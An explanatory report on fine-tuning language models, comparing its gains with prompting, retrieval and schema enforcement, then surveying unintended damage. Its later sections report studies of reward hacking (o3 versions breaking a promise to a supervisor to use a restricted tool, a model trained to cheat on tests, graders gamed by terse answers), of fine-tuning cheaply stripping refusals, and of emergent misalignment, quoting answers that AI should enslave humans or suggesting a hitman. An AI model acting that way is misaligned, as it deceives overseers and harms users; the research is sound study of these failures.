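OpenAI chose these cases for a product announcement that doesn't include customers who gained nothing from fine-tuning, so the figures can't show a typical gain. OpenAI also didn't report test sizes or how much work had gone into the original prompts. GPT-3 was also a pretrained model, and starting from one tends to exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. In the announcement's two comparisons with prompting, fine-tuned GPT-3 was two to four times as accurate as prompted GPT-3 on school maths problems, and fine-tuning gave 17% more accurate results than prompting at Elicit, a research assistant that extracts claims from academic papers.

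OpenAI also said that each doubling of the training data tended to improve quality by about the same amount. On that pattern, going from 100 examples to 200 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

### Smaller gains from better starting models

GPT-3.5 Turbo already followed instructions when OpenAI opened it to fine-tuning in August 2023. OpenAI mostly advertised fine-tuning as a way to get consistent formatting, a steadier tone and shorter prompts. It also said that in early tests a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match or outperform GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks, but it gave no scores.

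Three months later OpenAI offered GPT-4 fine-tuning to a limited group. In *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), it said preliminary results showed that GPT-4 needed more work to achieve meaningful improvements, compared with the "substantial gains" from GPT-3.5. It repeated the warning after August 2024 in *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. OpenAI gave no figures either time, so the size of the drop is unknown. A smaller gain is unsurprising, because a model that already does most of a task correctly has fewer errors left to remove. The 2023 announcement also introduced a new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that did 38% better on OpenAI's internal tests of following formats such as JSON, a standard layout for data that programs exchange. Three months earlier, OpenAI had given reliable formatting as one of the main reasons to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

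More extensive work could still improve results. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how OpenAI and SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, spent several weeks fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The quality of conversation summaries rose by 35% and accuracy at recognising what a customer wanted rose by 33%, both compared with ordinary GPT-4. Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning were not enough for the legal software company Harvey, so OpenAI built it a custom model, changing every stage of training and adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law.

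The results released with GPT-4o fine-tuning are harder to interpret because they are scores for complete products, which have other components besides the model. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI reported that the software company Cosine had scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, which was the best result at the time. Another company, Distyl, had come first with 71.83% on BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL (the usual language for querying databases). The next system on BIRD used a different model and was only 1.5 points behind. OpenAI, which began winding down its fine-tuning platform in 2026, never published scores for the same products running on ordinary GPT-4o. Those scores would have isolated the effect of fine-tuning and shown how much the gain had shrunk.

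### Supervised fine-tuning against prompted models

*LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early comparison. It came from a team at Predibase, a company whose business includes fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned ten open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters separately on each of 31 tasks, using the same LoRA settings throughout, which produced 310 models. The average score rose from 0.301 to 0.688 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, averaged 0.661, and 224 of the 310 models beat it on the task they were tuned for.

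The gains were largest where the starting score was lowest. Gemma-2b rose 51 points, from 0.145 to 0.657, while Mistral-7b-instruct rose 26, from 0.462 to 0.724. These figures show the same pattern that OpenAI described for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The ten-point lead over GPT-4 reported in the abstract is based on whichever of the ten fine-tuned models scored highest on each task's test. The average fine-tuned model led by 2.7 points. The prompts were also deliberately plain, with at most one example. GPT-4 and all ten untuned models scored below 0.02 at labelling Reuters news articles by topic, which suggests that the prompt did not convey the labelling scheme. The best fine-tuned model still had a median lead of about 8 points across tasks, so a few such tasks don't explain the whole result. But GPT-4 did much better on broader tasks, scoring 0.829 on Python programming against 0.433 for the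 best fine-tuned model, and 0.774 against 0.589 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

More recent work gives the general models better prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025, revised May 2026) studied patent classification at the information company Clarivate. One dataset had five categories with one correct label per document, and the other had 14 categories with any number of labels per document. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones. They tried each general model with no examples, with five examples, and with instructions to reason briefly before answering.

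Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples did best among the general models, scoring 0.823 on the first dataset and 0.752 on the second. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.853 and 0.819 after supervised fine-tuning on prompts and correct labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, scored only 0.21 and 0.17 when prompted with no examples, while a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with an added layer for choosing categories scored 0.860 and 0.785. Fine-tuning raised the small model's scores by roughly 0.6, but left it less than 0.04 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on each dataset.

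The test sets had 400 and 533 documents, so leads of three or four points are not firmly established. Training was also erratic. One of four training runs of the Llama model failed on the first dataset and three of four failed on the second, and a separate run on the second scored 0.858 instead of 0.785. The label format also mattered a great deal in SFT. On the second dataset, a Mistral model scored 0.262 when trained to answer with single letters and 0.838 when trained to answer with a JSON list. A conventional text classifier with 149 million parameters did about as well as the fine-tuned language models (0.852 and 0.806). It also processed about 90 documents a second, against about two for the Llama model, so a business may not need a language model for plain classification.

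*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) reports closer results on a harder task, in which a model has to work out which functions call which others when a program runs. After SFT on 8,454 programs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.2, just below Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.9. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.1, above GPT-5.4 at 60.0. The researchers attribute much of the gain to "bookkeeping", meaning that the models learned the benchmark's conventions for recording an answer. They conclude that this amount of SFT did not teach the models the reasoning needed to correct the remaining errors.

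The general models in that study saw no examples, so they had less chance to learn those conventions. The same is true of the general models in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares them with small models on relation extraction, or identifying how two things named in a text are connected. The best fine-tuned models, with at most 3 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.4 on all seven general-purpose datasets. By default, GPT-5.4 also did no extended reasoning before it answered.

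### Reinforcement fine-tuning against prompted models

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater ran a stronger test of prompting, described in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026). Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the fine-tuning service they used. The six tasks came from investors' daily work, such as judging whether a news article matters to a professional investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with prompts that simply stated the task. The firm's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some tasks. For example, having the models sort articles into three groups (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant) worked better than having them choose between relevant and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to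 the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic tools for improving prompts added nothing further.

RFT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, from 44.8% to 84.7%. That is about 30% fewer errors than the best prompted model made, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task. Ordinary GRPO, however, had reached only 73.5%, which is worse than prompting. The researchers got past the prompted models by making three changes to the training:

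- They alternated between tasks one batch at a time.
- They used a different loss function with limits on the size of updates.
- They penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, which they replaced whenever accuracy on held-back data reached a new high.

Removing any one of these changes cut accuracy back to 72–75%. A customer using an off-the-shelf training recipe would have done better to keep prompting a frontier model (one of the most capable general models available).

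Models trained on labels from non-experts did poorly, and many of those labels were wrong. The researchers trained a model on the non-expert labels, looked for examples where it still disagreed with the label, and sent only those to experts. The researchers think fine-tuning did better because the task called for judgment that investors could show in examples more easily than they could describe in instructions.

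In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the BIRD benchmark, again using Tinker. Their team included one researcher from the earlier study. They found errors in more than half of the reference queries they sampled from the benchmark's training set, and in 52.8% of the items in its smaller test set. On a corrected test set, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 88.6% after RFT on corrected training data and 91.4% after the researchers also improved the grader.

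The original grader gave full marks to any query that returned the right result on one test database. In a pilot run, almost a third of the queries it rewarded were not equivalent to the correct one and could fail on a different database. The team added an equivalence checker and reduced the reward when the checker found a difference. Of the failures they analysed, 24.2% came from the model ignoring information in the prompt, so they also rewarded it for turning each supplied fact into an explicit condition.

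When the fine-tuned model wrote 16 queries and took a majority vote on their results, accuracy rose only from 91.4% to 93.0%, while the cost per question rose from $0.035 to $0.56. Voting mostly removes errors that vary between runs, so the model probably repeats most of the remaining errors. The researchers compare the 93.0% with a human score of 92.96%, but the comparison is approximate because the human score was already on BIRD's leaderboard in 2024, before these corrections.

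| Study | Fine-tuned model | General model | Prompting of the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 31 tasks | 0.756 (best of ten on each task) | GPT-4, 0.661 | Plain, at most one example |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, two patent datasets | Mistral-7B, 0.853 and 0.819 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.823 and 0.752 | Five examples |
| *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 71.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 72.9 | No examples |
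| Thinking Machines, six financial tasks | Qwen3-235B, 84.7% | Best of several, 78.2% | Written by experts |

These studies report average accuracy, not pass^k, so they do not measure consistency directly. Most of the researchers had also set out to make fine-tuning work.

### A case where prompting won

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts automatically. The program runs a system on a few training examples, then gives a language model a record of what happened, including any error messages or grader comments, and has it rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA adds it to a pool. The prompts it revises further are mostly those that are the best in the pool on at least one example, which keeps the search from settling too early on a single approach.

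The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B across six tasks, including answering questions from several documents, following precise instructions and solving competition maths problems. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
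| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did best where a task had rules that somebody could write down. For example, one of its prompts for document search specified that the second query should look for what the first had missed, while the original prompt had only named the inputs and the output. GRPO had to learn the same rule from scores alone. GRPO won only on AIME, where written instructions may help less.

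The Bridgewater researchers found that automatic prompt tools added nothing, but their tools started from instructions that experts had already refined, while GEPA started from almost bare prompts. Both studies found that a strong prompt can beat ordinary GRPO. Neither compared GEPA with the more elaborate recipe that won on the financial tasks.

Prompts can also be reused on other models. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Optimising directly for GPT-4.1 Mini gave 65.2. LoRA's matrices work only with the model they were trained for, so changing models means training again.

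### Which remedy suits which failure

If a model misinterprets a request, adding examples to the prompt is the easiest fix to try. Five examples raised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the two patent datasets by 3.8 and 5.8 points. They raised the small Llama model's score on one dataset and lowered it on the other, and both scores remained far below a usable level. The model also has to process the examples again with every request. In 2021, OpenAI argued for fine-tuning partly because a prompt had room for only a few examples. That argument weakened as the limit on prompt length grew, and by late 2023 GPT-4 Turbo could take the equivalent of more than 300 pages of text.

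When a model lacks facts, they are best supplied through retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. In 2024, OpenAI recommended retrieval for extending what a model knows and fine-tuning for changing how it behaves. Retrieval also makes updates simple, since replacing a document takes effect at once. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for a new type of AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of corrections, its programs used on average 4.25% of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic. Adding retrieved sections of technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. With an optimised prompt, GPT-4o reached 26.85% without looking anything up during the task. However, retrieval can't make a model use the documents it receives. Training can correct faults of this kind, such as the SQL model's tendency to ignore supplied information.

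When a model's output has the wrong layout, enforcing a schema is more dependable than fine-tuning. A schema is a formal description of the fields an answer must contain and the values they may take. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI's software enforces one. The software converts the schema into a grammar, then, before each token is generated, sets the probability of every token the grammar doesn't allow to zero. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, GPT-4 from June 2023 followed the schema less than 40% of the time. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to understand schemas followed it 93% of the time, and the same model with enforcement did so 100% of the time.

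Schemas can now control the format of a model's output, which was one of the oldest reasons for fine-tuning. In the ticket-labelling example, a schema can guarantee that the answer is "billing", "technical" or "account", but not that the label is correct. OpenAI warned that values inside the JSON may be wrong. A refusal, or an answer cut off at the length limit, can also break the format.

Sometimes switching to a newer model is enough to fix a problem. The rise from under 40% to 93% on schemas came from newer general models, without any enforcement. Newer models helped less with the investors' tasks, where GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. On BIRD's public leaderboard, which still has the flawed answers, the top score rose from Distyl's 72% in 2024 to 82% in 2026, so a business that had fine-tuned GPT-4o would have had to keep improving its system to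 match the top score.

The models available for fine-tuning also improve quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If general benchmark scores are a good guide to its task, a business that wants both frontier performance and control of the weights may need to wait only a few months.

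### Where fine-tuning still pays

Fine-tuning's clearest remaining advantage is in running a small model at high volume. The customer-service company Intercom was spending $250,000 a month to summarise text with a GPT model, which it replaced with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (Bronsdon, 2026, *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*). Small models also answer faster, and a fine-tuned model of any size can work with a shorter prompt because the instructions are in its weights. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut its prompts by 80%. OpenAI reported that the savings in cost and time let Indeed go from under a million messages a month to about 20 million.

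Shorter prompts save money only if the provider doesn't charge much more for a fine-tuned model. When fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo began in August 2023, a thousand input tokens cost $0.012 on a fine-tuned version and $0.0015 on the ordinary one. A prompt 90% shorter would have cut the input bill by only 20%, and output tokens also cost eight times as much as on the ordinary model. In November OpenAI lowered the fine-tuned input price to $0.003, against $0.001 for the latest ordinary model. A prompt 90% shorter then cut the input bill by 70%, although output still cost three times as much.

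Results from the company Noeri suggest that the cost advantage persists against newer models. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) compares specialised versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. On a benchmark of business operations, the best specialised version completed 50.4% of tasks at about 2 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35.8% at about 39 cents, and GPT-6.2 Sol completed 22.0% at 4 cents or more. On a set of legal tasks, the specialised model completed 40.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 18.5%. Noeri sells this kind of specialisation. Its process changes the data and the surrounding software as well as the model, so the figures measure the performance of the whole tailored system rather than the gain from fine-tuning alone.

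RFT also needs a grader that measures the right thing, which even a precise grader can fail to do. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a team building a company's in-house model used automatic checks to reward it for meeting format requirements. The scores rose quickly while the answers became shorter and less useful. When one user asked a question and required certain initials in the reply, the model returned only the initials. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes a similar failure with a grader that made no errors. The model had to cite the smallest set of features that justified a conclusion, but the reward penalised a missing feature more than an unnecessary one. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose slightly while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%.

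A strict reward can also make training less effective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave worse results than rewarding partly correct answers, even when the final test counted only exact matches. The average share of exact answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward.

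A model can still be unreliable after its success rate triples, and one that improved this much still failed on about 70% of questions. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that a Stanford lab had used RFT to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to convert chemical names into formulas, raising its accuracy from 15% to 50%. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), small agents that had to choose among many tools scored between 2 and 3 out of 10 before RFT and came close to a much larger model, Kimi-K2 Thinking, afterward. But Kimi-K2 Thinking scored only 4.38 with all the tools loaded, so an agent that matched it would still fall well short on most tasks.

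## What can fine-tuning damage when nobody intends harm?

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others. Teams can easily miss the damage because they tend to test the model only on the task they trained it for. Some of the damage is mundane, as when a model answers every question with a single letter. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and in some experiments a narrow set of bad examples led a model to give malicious answers to innocent questions.

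### Lost skills and invented facts

A habit a model learns on one task can spread to others. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the training sets called for one-letter or yes/no answers, and some of the models then answered unrelated questions the same way, even though those questions needed a paragraph. RFT can also make a model lose some abilities, as it did in the maths experiments on repeated training.

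Fine-tuning can also make a model invent more facts, or "hallucinate". A business might train a model on questions and answers about its products, hoping to teach it the catalogue. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with questions that a model had to answer from memory, varying the share of training examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with what it knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. The researchers concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

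*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares several explanations for why training on new facts leads to mistakes, and finds that a main cause is interference between new facts and similar old ones. When a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even with many new facts of this kind. If the training had taught a general habit of guessing, mistakes should have appeared in both cases. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which the names in newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

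*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews studies that found the same problem in long answers and in general instruction data. It also compares ways of limiting training examples to information the model has already learned. Retrieval avoids the problem for the product catalogue because the facts stay in documents outside the weights.

### Learning to please the grader

If an RFT grader always rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to get high grades behaves exactly like one that does what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tells them apart by training two copies of a model on invented articles and papers that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must have affected their behavior.

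The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a cruder example. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

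OpenAI's run was far larger than a typical customer's job, so these figures don't show how large this effect is in ordinary RFT. A more specialised kind of training, in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was trained to cheat on tests, also produced the effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A similar version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, changed much less.

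### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can undo some of a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's service and fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5 at each stage.

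| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples didn't cover.

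The other three datasets are ordinary collections of requests and helpful answers, the kind a well-meaning customer might use. Fine-tuning on them did less damage, but a customer would have had no reason to expect any. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests. More aggressive training settings generally made the damage worse, but additional passes over the data did not necessarily.

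The best evidence on newer models comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. Refusals weakened in 84 of these, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

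The type of data made a large difference. Refusals weakened in 81 of the 90 runs on general or coding instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 runs on school maths or medical exam questions. All three were runs of OLMo-2-13B on the maths questions. Most of the runs used LoRA and only 1,600 examples. Changing all the weights did more damage. Two models that had complied with 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests complied with between 41% and 84% after this kind of training.

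Training a model on a narrow task therefore seems less risky for a business than training it on general conversations, though other results make this less certain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same set of maths questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Cao and colleagues' runs that model still complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training on chat summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% but hardly changed the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The effect depends on the model and the training settings as well as the data.

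One hosted model, however, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service that year. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safety measures during or after training, so the result describes the service as a whole rather than the effect of training on the weights. None of these studies tested the largest closed models of 2026.

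### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself caused the damage. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. This did far less harm than training on the datasets' original answers to the same questions, so the content or style of the original answers must cause most of the damage. This may be because the SFT gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, and p is fairly high for a model's own answers.

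Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose a pretrained model has a 0.9 probability of opening its reply to a harmful request compliantly, and a 0.9 probability of giving a harmful answer after such an opening. It then gives a harmful answer 81% of the time. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the rate falls to 0.09%. The model looks very safe, but its behaviour after a compliant opening hasn't changed. If later training raises the probability of a compliant opening to 0.3, the rate climbs to 27%.

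The researchers found several signs that real models work roughly like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the token probabilities of this model and a Gemma chat model differed greatly from those of their pretrained versions over the first few tokens, and much less after that. The pretrained version of Llama 2, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with one of several refusal phrases, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%.

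Safety training mostly affects the start of an answer because models get little training in stopping once they have begun to comply. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that a grader would penalise. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that changing the order of training can extend the effect further into the answer.

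Nothing in ordinary SFT protects these first few tokens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines a harmless dataset as one with no harmful content and no refusals. The loss depends only on the customer's examples, so with such a dataset, weakening refusals doesn't raise the loss. Training on Alpaca makes a direct, helpful opening more likely for ordinary requests. The model processes harmful requests with the same weights, so a helpful opening can become more likely for them too. Some developers add a penalty to RFT for drifting from the starting model, but this helps only partly, because the standard version measures the drift on the training prompts.

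Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on chat summaries with a strong limit on how far the first five tokens of its answers could drift. Its rate of harmful answers was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the limit, and its summaries were almost as good. This supports their explanation that the damage is concentrated at the start of the answer, since protecting only the opening would have achieved little if the damage were spread evenly.

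Another possible cause is that the model forgets which requests are harmful, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested in 2023. Cao and colleagues tested this by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

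The change appeared slightly later, at the last token the model processes before it begins its answer. At that token, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions. The gap was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more. The model computes the first token of its answer at this position, so the result fits well with the idea that safety depends on the opening of the answer.

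Fine-tuning changes the activity at this position in any case. A probe for the length of the request also got worse there, though its decline tracked the loss of refusals less closely. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe can show what information a model carries but not whether the model uses it. Still, the fine-tuned models evidently kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so a repair doesn't have to teach it again.

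These explanations may be incomplete. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists others, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, and that similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety training data matters.

### How much safety scores vary

A customer can check for this kind of damage by running a safety test before and after fine-tuning, but a single run of the test can mislead. Fraser and colleagues showed this with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly for five passes over the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that determine random choices in training such as the order of the examples. They tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and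 recorded the share it fulfilled.

Every combination of model and dataset became substantially less safe, but the size of the change varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models with identical data and settings fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes, depending on the seed. The temperature was 0.7, so some of that gap comes from random sampling of the answers. But with 440 requests, sampling alone gives a score a standard deviation of at most about two points, so the training seed probably explains much of the difference. Cao and colleagues saw a similar problem in larger models, where three seeds for the same model and data gave results that differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

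On average, the Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Results also varied more between repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model than between repeated tests of the original. One Llama model scolded the user for a hateful request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

Refusals are somewhat random even without fine-tuning. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a test that samples one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and evaluators should sample at least three answers per prompt. Models switched between refusing and complying more than twice as often at a temperature of 1 as at 0.

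Results also differ on the effect of longer training. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, additional passes over the data either made models less safe or left them as unsafe as earlier passes had made them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian research institute, mostly saw damage in the first two passes and some recovery later. Their two 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they had started, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes ended up safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B got worse on average. They point out that customers are likely to use the final checkpoint, since it usually does best on the task.

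The judge can cause errors too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. When a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so a loss of ordinary skill looked like a loss of safety. Even for models that wrote normal answers, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of compliance often led to different conclusions, since a model may comply with a request but give a useless answer. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, two different judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from the LoRA models, so the choice of judge can't explain the weakened refusals there.

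### Emergent misalignment

A model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still become harmful in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they named emergent misalignment and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and an answer that didn't mention it. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

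The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Another suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

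Several comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either if the users in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly malicious, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. A test of refusals alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

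Asking for answers formatted as Python code also made misaligned answers more common and revealed them in some models that had seemed unaffected. Stopping training early doesn't look like a dependable remedy. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on secure code and on insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, and both misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code kept growing.

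Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a pretrained model, so safety training isn't the cause. They had to put their questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code. This made the results harder to judge, since some answers could count either as insecure code or as misalignment.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

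### Why a narrow fault spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. RFT could cause it too. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, it became misaligned in several subjects. Because a grader's score carries much less information than a written example, the researchers take this result as a sign that training draws on something the model already represents.

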